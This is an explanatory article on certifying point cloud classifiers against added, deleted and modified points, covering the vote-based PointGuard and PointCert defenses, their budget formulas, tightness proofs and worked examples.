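# Certifying point cloud classifiers by voting over subsets: random subsampling and hashed partitioning

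## What does a certificate against added, deleted and modified points promise?

A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with three coordinates and sometimes a colour. A laser scanner or depth camera can produce thousands of points from the surface of a single object. A point cloud classifier, nowadays a neural network, takes such a set and returns one label from a fixed list, such as chair, car or guitar. Self-driving cars, grasping robots and augmented reality all use these classifiers, and several research groups have shown that an attacker can make them fail by adding, deleting or moving a few points.

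A certificate proves that adding, deleting or modifying up to a stated number of points in a particular cloud cannot change the label the classifier gives it. Two systems produce such certificates by voting. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies many random subsets of the cloud and returns the most frequent label. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) forms the subsets with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a point's coordinates into a number that looks random. This number determines which of several hundred subsets the point belongs to.

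### How few points an attack needs

Both systems use an ordinary network, called the base classifier, to label each subset. Any network can fill this role, and the published experiments use two. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that works directly on raw points. It computes many features for each point separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. This step, called max pooling, makes the order of the points irrelevant. DGCNN, from *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (2018), computes features from each point together with its neighbours before pooling them into one description of the cloud. Both networks are old, but newer ones are only slightly more accurate on untampered shapes. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026) lists an accuracy of 90.7% for PointNet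 and 92.1 to 92.9% for four recent pre-trained networks.

With max pooling, at most one point per feature determines the output, so removing the rest has no effect. When Qi and colleagues removed half the points of each test cloud, accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points. PointNet is therefore robust to accidental loss, but an attacker can choose where to add points, and a single well-placed point can supply the largest value for many features at once. Li and colleagues base their method on the related observation that the points with the most influence on the pooled features are often corrupted outliers.

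Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, attacked clouds of 1,024 points by moving a small number of them. Their method ranks the points by how strongly the network's error responds to each, picks a group whose joint movement raises the error more than separate movements would, and then optimizes the displacements with a penalty for visible distortion. Moving two points fooled PointNet on 87.8% of the shapes in one test set and 89.3% in another. Moving five raised the success rates to 98.0% and 96.8%, and moving about 30 raised them to 100%. Against DGCNN and two newer networks, the attack reached 100% with 49 to 62 moved points. The attack also works on physical objects. When the group stuck small 3D-printed patches on printed shapes and scanned them again, PointNet mislabelled the result. Zhang and colleagues found that adding or modifying a single point in clouds of 10,000 substantially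 reduced the accuracy of an undefended network.

Many defenses come without a proof, and their record is poor. DUP-Net discards outlying points before it classifies the rest, but Liu and colleagues report that a later attack still had high success rates against it. Other groups trained networks on attacked examples, and Zhang and colleagues cite attacks designed for those networks that succeeded every time. Good results against existing attacks are weak evidence that a defense will withstand new ones, which is why a proof is desirable.

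### What the attacker may do, and how to count it

In both papers the attacker may add new points, delete existing ones and modify them, in any combination, and may put a new or modified point anywhere at all. No rule keeps the altered shape plausible. The attacker in *Less Is More*, who only moves points and pays a penalty for moving them far, is a mild special case. The one limit is on the number of points. Since the proof covers every cloud within that limit, it makes no difference how much the attacker knows about the network or how clever the search for harmful points is. (Randomized smoothing, an older technique that adds Gaussian noise to every point, needs the number of points to stay the same and therefore covers modifications only.)

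To count the changes, the two papers use the same distance. Write P for the original cloud, P′ for the altered one, |P| for the number of points in P, and P ∩ P′ for the points that both clouds contain. Then

d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|.

If an attacker deletes two points from a cloud of ten and adds three new ones, the altered cloud has eleven points, eight of them from the original. The distance is therefore 11 − 8 = 3. This is less than the five changes the attacker made because one modification can replace a deletion and an addition, so modifying two points and adding one could produce the same cloud. In general, the distance is the smallest number of additions, deletions and modifications that turns P into P′. If the attacker only adds, only deletes or only modifies r points, the distance is r.

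The convention matters when comparing results across papers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a defense for training sets, counts the items that are in exactly one of the two sets. Each modification therefore adds two to the distance, and the example above has distance five.

The distance treats a point that moves slightly the same as one that moves far, because in both cases the old coordinates no longer appear in the cloud. It therefore suits attacks that change a few points arbitrarily. A slight shift of the whole cloud might look harmless, but it modifies every point and so has the largest distance that modifications can produce.

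### Budgets and accuracies

The certified budget of a cloud, which the papers call the "certified perturbation size", is the largest number of added, deleted or modified points for which the voted label provably stays the same. If g is the voting classifier, a budget of t means g(P′) = g(P) for every P′ with d(P, P′) ≤ t. The budget differs from cloud to cloud, and it can be larger if we assume the attacker uses only one kind of change, such as deletions.

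In practice a defender sees only the cloud that arrives, not the clean one, but can still use the certificate because the distance from P to P′ is the same as the distance from P′ to P. Suppose the arriving cloud has a certified budget of 20 and the attacker changed at most 20 points. Then the clean cloud is within that budget, and the classifier would have given it the same label.

A classifier can have a large certified budget on a cloud and still label it wrongly. One that labels every cloud "chair", for example, has an unlimited budget on all of them. Both papers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the fraction of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified budget of at least r. Clean accuracy is measured on the original test clouds, and empirical accuracy is measured after one particular attack on them.

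An invented test set of five clouds shows how the measures relate. The attacker may change up to ten points in each.

| Cloud | Label on the clean cloud | Certified budget | Label after one known attack with ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 40 | right |
| B | right | 12 | right |
| C | right | 6 | right |
| D | right | 3 | wrong |
| E | wrong | 25 | wrong |

Clean accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. Certified accuracy at ten points is 40%, since only A and B have both a correct label and a sufficient budget; E has a budget of 25, but its label is wrong. Empirical accuracy is 60%. The table does not determine accuracy under the worst possible attack. A and B stay correct under any attack of up to ten points, so that accuracy is at least 40%. D and E are wrong under an attack that has been carried out, so it is at most 60%. The same attack failed on C, but a better one might succeed.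 Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and empirical accuracy is an upper bound.

This asymmetry limits what the comparisons in the literature can show. An undefended network has no certificate, so researchers compare its empirical accuracy with the certified accuracy of a defended one. If the certified figure is higher, the defended classifier is more robust at that number of points, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack and empirical accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack. If the certified figure is lower, the comparison doesn't show which classifier is more robust. Liu and colleagues found that under deletion the undefended network could score above the certified accuracy of their system, which they attributed to weak deletion attacks. Zhang and colleagues later saw every method do much better under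 deletion than under other attacks of the same size, and gave the same explanation. It may be correct, but PointNet's tolerance for missing points suggests another possibility, that deleting points is a less effective way to attack this type of network.

### The test sets

Most of the published figures come from ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-designed models in 40 categories, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers sample points from the surface of each model, which gives a complete point cloud with no noise or background. In *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) doubted that accuracy on such shapes carries over to real scans. They assembled ScanObjectNN from scans of real rooms, with 2,902 objects in 15 categories, in one version with background and one without. PointNet's clean accuracy was 89.2% on ModelNet40, 79.2% on the scanned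 objects alone and 73.3% with background. DGCNN's was 92.2%, 86.2% and 82.8%. Zhang and colleagues test on ModelNet40 and both versions of ScanObjectNN.

Liu and colleagues used ModelNet40 and ScanNet, a set of 1,513 scanned indoor scenes that was also a source for ScanObjectNN. From these scenes they extracted 6,263 training and 2,061 test clouds in 16 categories, with six numbers per point instead of three.

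A certified budget means little without the number of points in the cloud, which varies between experiments even when the datasets share a name. Every cloud in the *PointGuard* experiments has 2,048 points, while those in the *PointCert* experiments have up to 10,000. A budget of 50 points is 2.4% of a 2,048-point cloud and 0.5% of a 10,000-point cloud. It would be 4.9% of the 1,024-point clouds that Tang and colleagues attacked.

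### Why a vote can give a guarantee

Suppose the base classifier labels nine subsets of a cloud separately, seven as "chair" and two as "stool", so the voted label is chair. An attacker then changes some points, and the changes reach two of the subsets. The other seven contain exactly the same points as before, so their labels don't change. In the worst case, both affected subsets switch from chair to stool, and chair still wins five to four. If the changes had reached a third subset, stool could have won five to four.

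The argument holds for any kind of base network. The proof assumes that the attacker can choose the label of every subset that contains a changed point or has lost one. This is pessimistic, since many networks would keep the same label after a small change to some subsets. It is still plausible, because a subset may hold only a few dozen points, and a single outlying point among them can dominate a max-pooling network.

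The margin is the winning label's share of the votes minus the runner-up's, which in the example is 7/9 − 2/9 = 5/9. Each touched subset can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. With a fixed number of subsets, the label is therefore safe as long as twice the share of touched subsets is below the margin, and here 4/9 is below 5/9. If the original vote had been six to three, the margin would have been 3/9 and two touched subsets could have overturned the label. A certificate thus needs a base classifier that gets most subsets right and a way of forming subsets that leaves most of them unaffected by the attack.

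The idea came from work on tampered training data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained many models on random samples of a training set and combined their predictions by voting. They used the same distance formula, applied to training examples rather than points. Levine and Feizi divided the training set with a hash function instead. The approach takes less work to set up for point clouds because one trained network can label all the subsets, whereas voting over training subsets requires a separate model for each.

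PointGuard draws subsets of points at random, so a changed point may appear in many subsets or in none, and only the probabilities can be controlled. PointCert uses a hash function to assign each point to exactly one subset. An added or deleted point therefore affects one vote, and a modified point affects at most two, because its new coordinates may place it in a different subset. In both systems, smaller subsets reduce each changed point's influence but give the base classifier less of the shape to work with. For a given margin, the number of points a certificate can cover depends on the share of votes that r changed points can affect.

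## How does random subsampling limit the votes an attacker can change?

PointGuard fixes a subset size k, much smaller than the number n of points in the cloud. It draws k points at random without replacement, so every set of k points is equally likely, and the base classifier labels the subset. A label's vote share is the probability that one such subset receives that label, which is also the fraction of all k-point subsets that receive it. PointGuard returns the label with the largest vote share.

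There are C(n,k) ways to choose k points from n. With 2,048 points and k = 16, that is about 4.3 × 10³⁹ subsets. No computer can label them all, so in practice PointGuard estimates the shares from a random sample and accepts a small error probability. The logic of the certificate doesn't depend on the estimation and is easier to follow if we assume the exact shares are known.

Liu and colleagues train the base network on random k-point subsets because a network trained on whole clouds labels such sparse clouds poorly, and good training produces larger vote margins.

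### Counting votes before and after an attack

Suppose a point cloud has ten points, and the classifier labels each of its 45 two-point subsets, giving 32 votes for "chair" and 13 for "stool". An attacker who modifies one point changes only the nine subsets that pair it with another point. The other 36 keep their labels. At worst, all nine votes switch from chair to stool, and chair still wins by 23 to 22.

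If the attacker modifies two points, only the 28 subsets made from the other eight points stay the same. The remaining 17 are replaced by new ones, so stool could win by 30 to 15. The certified budget for modifications is one point.

For the general case, let the original cloud P have n points and the attacked cloud P′ have t points, with s points in common. The subsets fall into three groups:

- C(n,k) − C(s,k) subsets exist only in the original cloud. Each contains at least one point that the attacker deleted or modified.
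- C(t,k) − C(s,k) subsets exist only in the attacked cloud. Each contains at least one point that the attacker added or modified.
- C(s,k) subsets exist in both clouds, and the base classifier gives them the same label both times.

Let p₁ be the winner's vote share on the original cloud and p₂ the runner-up's. The winner starts with p₁·C(n,k) votes. It can lose at most one vote for every subset in the first group, so after the attack it has at least

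p₁·C(n,k) − [C(n,k) − C(s,k)] votes.

The runner-up starts with p₂·C(n,k) votes. It loses none if the first group contained none of its votes, and it gains at most the whole second group, so it ends with at most

p₂·C(n,k) + [C(t,k) − C(s,k)] votes.

Every other label started with no more votes than the runner-up, so the same limit covers all of them. The winner is safe if the first number is larger than the second. Dividing both by C(n,k) and writing d for the margin p₁ − p₂ gives the condition

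C(t,k)/C(n,k) − 2·C(s,k)/C(n,k) + 1 < d.

The defender doesn't know how many points the attacker added or deleted, but if the distance between the clouds is r, then t must lie between n − r and n + r, and s = max(n, t) − r. This gives the main theorem of Liu and colleagues, that the certified budget is the largest r for which the condition holds at every t in that range.

### What the Neyman–Pearson lemma adds

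Levine and Feizi (2019) used the same kind of counting for image classification in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their classifier votes over random selections of k pixels and hides the rest of the image. They showed that if an attacker changes r of an image's n pixels, no label's vote share can move by more than 1 − C(n−r,k)/C(n,k), so the winning label is safe when the margin exceeds twice that amount. Replacing pixels with points gives exactly PointGuard's condition for modified points. Their result has no counterpart for added or deleted points, because an attack doesn't change the number of pixels in an image.

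Liu and colleagues instead use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another. Many different classifiers could give the winner a share of p₁ on the original cloud. They use the lemma to find the one that leaves the winner with the smallest share on the attacked cloud.

We can find the worst classifier by dividing each subset's probability of being drawn from the original cloud by its probability of being drawn from the attacked one. We then assign the winner's label to subsets in order of this ratio, highest first, until the winner's share on the original cloud reaches p₁. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, describe this as a greedy algorithm. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the same step as a knapsack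 problem. Each subset given the winner's label can add to the winner's share before and after the attack, and the worst classifier chooses subsets that reach p₁ before the attack while keeping the share afterwards as small as possible.

The greedy choice is optimal because any other classifier with the same share on the original cloud must move some of the winner's votes from subsets with a high ratio to subsets with a lower or equal one. This can only raise the winner's share on the attacked cloud or leave it unchanged. Jia and colleagues prove this in a few lines of algebra for their work on tampered training data, and Liu and colleagues reuse that version of the lemma.

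In PointGuard the ratio takes only three values. It is infinite for subsets found only in the original cloud, zero for those found only in the attacked cloud, and C(t,k)/C(n,k) for those found in both. The worst classifier therefore gives the winner's label first to every subset found only in the original cloud, and then to enough shared subsets to reach p₁. It assigns the runner-up's label in the reverse order, starting with the subsets found only in the attacked cloud. This gives the same two bounds we got by counting.

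So counting is enough to show that the label is safe, without the lemma. The lemma adds that neither bound can be improved, because for each one some classifier with the same vote share meets it exactly. The lemma also works where counting fails, such as with Gaussian noise. Any noisy version of a cloud can then arise both before and after the attack, so there is no untouched group to count.

### Why modified, added and deleted points have different budgets

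If the attacker makes only one kind of change, r determines t and s, and the condition becomes simpler.

| The attacker only | t | s | The label is safe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| modifies r points | n | n − r | 1 − C(n−r,k)/C(n,k) < d/2 |
| adds r points | n + r | n | C(n+r,k)/C(n,k) − 1 < d |
| deletes r points | n − r | n − r | 1 − C(n−r,k)/C(n,k) < d |

Suppose a cloud has 2,048 points, each subset has 16, and the vote is 90% to 10%, a margin of 0.8. Liu and colleagues do not work through this case, but their conditions certify the prediction against up to 64 modified points, 76 added points or 195 deleted points. Modifying 64 points affects 39.9% of the subsets, just under half the margin, and modifying a 65th would raise this to 40.4%. Deleting 195 points removes 79.95% of the subsets, just under the full margin, and deleting one more would remove over 80%.

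Deletion has the largest budget because it only removes votes. The winner may lose the vote of every subset that contained a deleted point, but no new subsets appear that could vote for the runner-up. Modifying a point removes the subsets that contained the old version and creates just as many that contain the new one, so the condition for modification has d/2 where the one for deletion has d.

Addition only creates subsets, but its budget differs from that of deletion because their effects diverge as the number of changed points grows. One added point creates new subsets amounting to 0.79% of the original number, and one deleted point removes 0.78%. Each further added point creates more subsets than the last, because it forms them with the earlier additions as well as with the original points. Each further deleted point removes fewer, because some of its subsets are already gone. Deleting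 195 points removes four fifths of the original subsets, while adding 195 creates more than three new subsets for every original one.

The same conditions give these budgets at other margins, again with n = 2,048 and k = 16:

| Margin | Modified points | Added points | Deleted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 23 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 43 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 60 | 113 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 76 | 195 |
| 1.0 | 86 | 90 | 2,032 |

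The last row shows a unanimous vote. The attacker can then delete all but 16 points without changing the prediction, because the one remaining subset is an original subset whose vote is already known. Against modification, even a unanimous vote protects against changes to only 86 points, or 4.2% of the cloud. Beyond that number, more than half of the subsets contain a modified point, and the runner-up could win with those alone. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) point out the same kind of ceiling in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, for classifiers that vote over partly hidden graphs. The only way to raise the ceiling is to change how the classifier draws its samples. In PointGuard that means changing the subset size k. The ceiling is 169 modified points with subsets of 8, and 10 with subsets of 128.

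An attacker can also mix modifications, additions and deletions. The general theorem covers this case, and the budget is the same as for modification alone, 64 points in the example. Suppose the attacker starts with r modifications. Turning one into a deletion removes the new subsets that contained the modified point and gains the attacker nothing. Turning one into an addition creates more subsets, but it also restores an original point and with it many of the winner's lost votes. This would help the attacker only if fewer than half of the ways to choose a subset's other k − 1 points avoided all the new points. Within the certified budget for modification, more than half always do. The argument holds at any margin, so the budget for mixed changes always equals the budget for modification.

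The formulas for PointGuard have no closed solution for r, but those of Jia and colleagues do, and they are almost the same. Their voting scheme samples with replacement, so the same item can appear twice in a sample and powers replace the binomial coefficients. The budget for modification is then the largest whole number below

n·(1 − (1 − d/2)^(1/k)),

the one for addition is the largest below n·((1 + d)^(1/k) − 1), and the one for deletion is the largest below n·(1 − (1 − d)^(1/k)). In the example these expressions come to 64.4, 76.6 and 195.99, which leads to the same three budgets. They also show how the budget scales. At a fixed margin it is proportional to the number of points in the cloud and roughly inversely proportional to the subset size. Raising k from 16 to 32, for example, halves the budget from 64 modified points to 32. In practice the margin would change as well.

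### The worst classifier

Liu and colleagues also prove that their budget is tight. For any larger number of points, there is a base classifier with the same two vote shares, and an attacked cloud, for which PointGuard's label changes or is tied with another. So no formula that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger budget.

The proof constructs this classifier. It gives the winner's label to every subset that contains a point the attacker will remove, and to enough of the shared subsets to bring the winner's share up to p₁. It gives the runner-up's label to every subset that contains a new point, and to a separate part of the shared subsets that makes up p₂. Any remaining subsets get other labels. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gave separate worst cases for the winner and the runner-up, and the construction shows that a single classifier can produce both. The shared subsets can always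 be divided this way because p₁ and p₂ add up to at most one.

With this classifier, an attacker needs to modify only two of the cloud's ten points to change the result. In the original cloud, all 17 subsets that contain either of those points vote chair. The other 28 subsets, which the attack leaves unchanged, cast 15 votes for chair and 13 for stool, so chair wins by 32 to 13. The attack switches the 17 votes from chair to stool, and stool wins by 30 to 15. Someone who knew only the original vote totals could not rule this out.

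A real network is very unlikely to behave like this. First, all the votes against the winner would have to come from subsets that contain none of the points the attacker removes. Second, the network would have to assign every subset containing a new point to the same rival class, whatever the other points in the subset are. The worst case for deletion assumes only the first condition, the one for addition only the second, and the one for modification both.

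We can roughly estimate how much the first one lowers the certificates. Suppose that in the example with 2,048 points the dissenting 10% of votes were spread evenly, so that subsets containing the attacker's points voted 90 to 10 like all the others. The attacker would then need to modify 74 points instead of 65 to threaten the label. The difference is modest, and most of the damage comes from the new subsets. For deletion the difference is much larger. With evenly spread dissent, the vote would stay at 90 to 10 however many points the attacker deleted, as long as 16 remained, whereas the certificate stops at 195. These figures aren't guarantees, since an attacker would look for points whose removal hurts the winner most, but they suggest that the certificate for deletion is the most pessimistic of the three.

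The second supposition is harder to dismiss, because a single outlying point can dominate a small subset in a network like PointNet. But someone attacking a voting system can't tailor the new points to one subset, since the same few points have to produce the same wrong label across a vast number of different subsets.

### What "no assumptions on the classifier" leaves open

Liu and colleagues state that the tightness theorem holds "if no assumptions on the point cloud classifier are made". The certificate uses only two numbers from the network, the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, so PointNet, DGCNN and a lookup table would all get the same budget if they produced the same shares. This is common in the wider literature on certificates by random sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, relies on what it calls model-agnostic bounds, which depend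 on a probability and the set of permitted attacks but not on the model. Such bounds are convenient because a defender can replace the network without redoing the proof. However, the true budget of a particular network may be larger than the certified one, and the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

Lee and colleagues measured the gap on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, using a classifier that votes over copies of each image with randomly altered pixels. Their certificate is tight in the same sense as PointGuard's. The case was small enough for them to try every change of one or two pixels and find the true accuracy under the worst attack.

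| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

The certificate is close to the true value when one pixel is changed, but about 15 percentage points too low when two are. The gap may be a different size for PointGuard, which uses a different kind of noise, and two pixels are far fewer than 64 points. But the experiment shows that a bound can be tight over all classifiers and still be loose for the one in use.

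Keeping a more detailed record of the votes could close some of the gap without any knowledge of the network's internals. Deletion is the clearest case, because every subset that remains after a deletion existed before it. If a defender recorded how the subsets containing each point voted, subtracting those votes from the total would give the exact outcome of deleting that point. Two or more deletions are harder to calculate because some subsets contain several of the deleted points, but the individual votes still determine the outcome. The two overall vote shares don't contain this information. For added and modified points, no such record would be enough, because the network has not classified the new subsets.

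Liu and colleagues suggest using knowledge about the classifier in future work, and research on other kinds of random voting gives some idea of what this could achieve. Lee and colleagues showed that the worst attack can be computed exactly for decision trees, because their structure is simple enough to analyse. In their experiment on molecules, the exact bounds on the predicted probability differed from the general ones by an average of 0.36 when the attacker changed one feature and 0.40 when the attacker changed two, which are large differences on a scale from zero to one.

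Neural networks are harder to analyse, but one can use a single known property without examining the rest of the network. Scholten and colleagues did this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph by passing messages along its edges. Their method deletes edges at random and counts an attacked node as harmful only in samples where a message from it reaches the node being classified. The resulting guarantees were considerably stronger than earlier ones that ignored how the network works.

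For PointNet, one could similarly ignore subsets in which a deleted point did not supply the maximum of any feature, since removing it cannot affect the output there. The gain would probably be small at k = 16, because PointNet computes far more than 16 features and nearly every point in a subset is likely to supply at least one maximum. Larger subsets would contain more points that supply no maximum, but the budget before any gain is also much smaller for them.

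Many point cloud networks are also designed so that their output stays the same when someone rotates or shifts the whole cloud. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, used this property to strengthen certificates based on Gaussian noise. The simpler of their two methods works with any certificate. If we can rotate an attacked cloud back to one that the certificate covers, the attacked cloud must get the same label. This would apply to PointGuard too, provided that the base classifier is unaffected by rotation, because the subsets rotate with the cloud. An attacker who modified 64 points would then gain nothing by also rotating the object, even though rotation changes every point's coordinates. The budget of 64 modified points would not increase.

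A third approach assumes a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, found that this assumption enlarges the certified distance for Gaussian noise. It looks less promising for PointGuard, whose attacker may put a point anywhere, because the limit constrains the output much less when a point moves across the cloud than when it moves slightly.

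## How does hashed partitioning limit the votes an attacker can change?

PointCert puts every point of a cloud in exactly one of m subsets, called buckets. Zhang and colleagues use 400 buckets for clouds of about 10,000 points, so a bucket contains 25 points on average.

### From coordinates to a vote

PointCert uses MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s that turns any string of characters into a whole number between 0 and 2¹²⁸ − 1. Changing a single character gives an unrelated number. The classifier works in four steps:

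1. Write each of a point's coordinates as a string, along with its colour values if it has any, and join the strings together.
2. Apply MD5 to the result and divide the output by m. The remainder is the number of the point's bucket.
3. Run the base classifier on every bucket that contains at least one point.
4. Return the label with the most votes. If several labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

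A point at (0.125, −0.480, 0.033), for example, becomes the string "0.125-0.4800.033". If the remainder is 137, the point goes into bucket 137 whatever else is in the cloud. Levine and Feizi had set the same requirement for dividing up training sets. The hash may depend only on the item itself, so an attacker cannot move an item to another bucket by changing other items, their number or their order.

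Assigning points to buckets in file order, with the first point going to the first bucket, the second to the next, and so on, would be simpler than hashing but easy to attack. Deleting the first point in the file would move every later point up one place and into a neighbouring bucket, so one deletion could change all 400 votes. Reordering the file could do the same without changing the cloud, because a point cloud is a set. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) assigns training examples by position only when the attacker cannot reorder them, and otherwise uses a hash. Graphs are easier to handle. GNNCert, a voting defense described in *AGNNCert* (2025), can hash node and edge numbers because its attacker changes only edges and node features, so the nodes keep their numbers.

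Ties need a fixed rule because a certificate guarantees that two clouds will get the same label. If PointCert broke ties at random, a cloud with a tied vote could be labeled a chair on one run and a stool on the next, even without an attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that certificates are meaningful only if predictions are reproducible. A defender could still break ties at random and certify only against attacks that leave the winner strictly ahead. A fixed order is slightly better because a winner that comes first in the order also survives a tie, which can add one point to the budget.

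The base classifier has to be reproducible too. PointNet ignores the order of the points in a bucket, but a network that is sensitive to order would need to receive them in a fixed order. A network that makes random choices would need a fixed seed. Levine and Feizi took both precautions when they trained their networks.

### Counting the affected buckets

Zhang and colleagues define the impact factor, τ, as the largest number of buckets that one change can affect. τ is 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for modifications, since a modified point can leave one bucket and enter another.

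Let M_y be the number of votes for the winning label y, and M_l the number for some other label l. An attacker who changes r points affects at most τr buckets. In the worst case all of these voted for y and now vote for l, which leaves y with M_y − τr votes and l with M_l + τr. The winner is safe from this rival if

M_y − τr ≥ M_l + τr + e_l,

where e_l is 1 if l comes before y in the order of labels and 0 if it comes after. This tie term is needed because a rival that comes first would win a tie. Solving for r, and taking the most dangerous rival, gives the certified budget:

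t = ⌊(M_y − max(M_l + e_l)) / 2τ⌋.

The maximum covers all labels other than y, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

The attacker can also change how many buckets vote. Adding a point to an empty bucket creates a vote for the rival, and deleting a bucket's only point removes a vote from the winner. Either change narrows the gap by only one vote, while switching a vote from the winner to the rival narrows it by two, so the formula still holds.

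Suppose 330 of the 400 buckets vote "chair", 40 vote "stool" and 30 vote for other labels. Chair comes before stool in the order, so there is no tie penalty. The gap is 290 votes, and the budget is 290/2 = 145 added or deleted points. For modified points it is 290/4 = 72.5, rounded down to 72.

| Attack | Buckets affected, at most | Chair, at least | Stool, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
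| 145 added or deleted | 145 | 185 | 185 | chair, by label order |
| 146 added or deleted | 146 | 184 | 186 | stool could win |
| 72 modified | 144 | 186 | 184 | chair |
| 73 modified | 146 | 184 | 186 | stool could win |

If stool came before chair, the first tie would go to stool. The budget for additions or deletions would fall to 144, and the budget for modifications would still be 72.

Deletion and addition have the same budget in PointCert, unlike in PointGuard, where a deletion only removes votes. Deleting a point in PointCert leaves its bucket in place with, say, 24 of its 25 points. The network has never labelled that smaller set, so the proof has to allow for any label.

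The formula doesn't depend on the number of points in the cloud. Even with a unanimous vote, 400 buckets can certify at most 200 added or deleted points, or 100 modified ones. More buckets would raise these limits, but each would then contain fewer points.

Zhang and colleagues set τ to 2 for mixed attacks. They need 2 even when the attacker only adds and deletes points, because their distance counts one deletion plus one addition as a single modification. For example, deleting 73 points and adding 73 others gives a distance of 73 but can affect 146 buckets.

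Setting τ to 2 for every mixture is safe but stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues instead add the insertions, the deletions and twice the modifications. In the example, an attacker might modify 50 points and add 45. The distance is 95, well over the mixed budget of 72, but the attack affects at most 2 × 50 + 45 = 145 buckets, so chair still wins. Levine and Feizi's distance, which counts the items in exactly one of the two sets, is also 145. With that distance, a single budget of 145 would cover every kind of attack in the example without τ.

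### Why the budget cannot be larger

Zhang and colleagues also prove that their budget is tight in the same sense as PointGuard's, again by constructing a classifier that produces the observed votes on the original cloud but fails on an attacked one.

Let l′ be the rival label with the largest value of M_l + e_l. To exceed the budget t by one, the attacker adds a point to each of t + 1 buckets that voted for y, or deletes one from each. For modifications, the attacker pairs up 2(t + 1) such buckets and moves a point from the first bucket of each pair to the second. The constructed classifier gives every altered bucket the label l′. This is consistent with the original votes because each altered bucket is a different set of points from the original buckets.

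The winner now has M_y − τ(t + 1) votes and the rival has M_l′ + τ(t + 1). Since t is a quotient rounded down, t + 1 is larger than the quotient itself, so

2τ(t + 1) > M_y − M_l′ − e_l′.

Moving terms across gives

M_l′ + τ(t + 1) + e_l′ > M_y − τ(t + 1),

which means that the rival wins, either outright or on the tie rule. In the example, 146 added points produce the count of 184 to 186 shown in the table. (For deletions the construction needs buckets with at least two points, since an emptied bucket casts no vote. With 25 points per bucket on average, this makes no practical difference.)

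For added points, this worst case may be closer to a real attack than PointGuard's, because the same few points don't have to change the predictions for many subsets at once. The attacker can design a separate point for each bucket, where it will be classified with only about 25 genuine points. Tang and colleagues fooled PointNet on most clouds of 1,024 points by moving two points, so many buckets would probably be misclassified if each received one well-chosen point. But the worst case also requires all the attacked buckets to switch to the same rival class, which is harder.

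Zhang and colleagues used a less specialized attack in their own experiments. It searched for points that raised the base classifier's average error over all the buckets, although each added point goes into only one bucket. An attack that targeted the buckets one at a time might do more damage.

For deletions, the assumption looks too pessimistic, since removing one point out of 25 would often leave the label unchanged. A defender could check this by deleting each point in turn, which would take about 10,000 extra runs of the base classifier on small sets. If the test showed that only 100 of the 330 chair buckets could change their label after losing one point, the attacker's first 100 deletions could narrow the gap by two votes each, but later ones could narrow it by at most one vote each on average. The certified number of deletions would then rise from 145 to 190. As with PointGuard, this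 is compatible with the tightness theorem because the test uses more than the vote counts, and no similar test would work for added points.

### Which hash to use

Any fixed function of a point's own coordinates gives a valid certificate. The choice matters because it determines how evenly the points spread over the buckets, and a network is more likely to mislabel a bucket with very few points.

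Zhang and colleagues compared MD5 with a simpler hash, which averages a point's coordinates, reads the first four digits of the average as a number and takes the remainder modulo m. Certified accuracy was higher with MD5, which they attributed to less variation in bucket sizes. Bucket sizes probably varied more with the simpler hash because the average retains some of the regularity of the object's surface, so some values occur more often than others, while MD5 removes such patterns.

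MD5 doesn't produce buckets of equal size. If 10,000 points fall into 400 buckets independently and at random, the bucket sizes have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The smallest bucket would typically have about 12 points and the largest about 40. With 2,048 points, the mean would be only about 5, and two or three buckets would usually be empty.

Uneven bucket sizes lower the average accuracy of the votes because of diminishing returns. A network's error usually falls quickly with the first few items and more slowly after that, so the accuracy lost in a bucket with 15 points exceeds the accuracy gained in one with 35. Levine and Feizi made this argument for training sets and tested it by comparing hashed subsets with subsets of equal size, which they created by sorting the images and dealing them out in order. Their hash was the sum of an image's pixel values, which resembles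 the averaging hash for points.

| Handwritten digits, 60,000 training images | Hashed | Equal sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 subsets: average accuracy of one network | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| 1,200 subsets: median certified number of changed labels | 460 | 485 |
| 3,000 subsets: average accuracy of one network | 55.0% | 57.7% |
| 3,000 subsets: median certified number of changed labels | 606 | 645 |

Making the buckets equal in size raised the median certificate by 5 to 6%, but by at most about 1% on photographs of objects and traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing better hash functions as future work. If point clouds behave like these training sets, though, more even buckets alone would improve only modestly on MD5.

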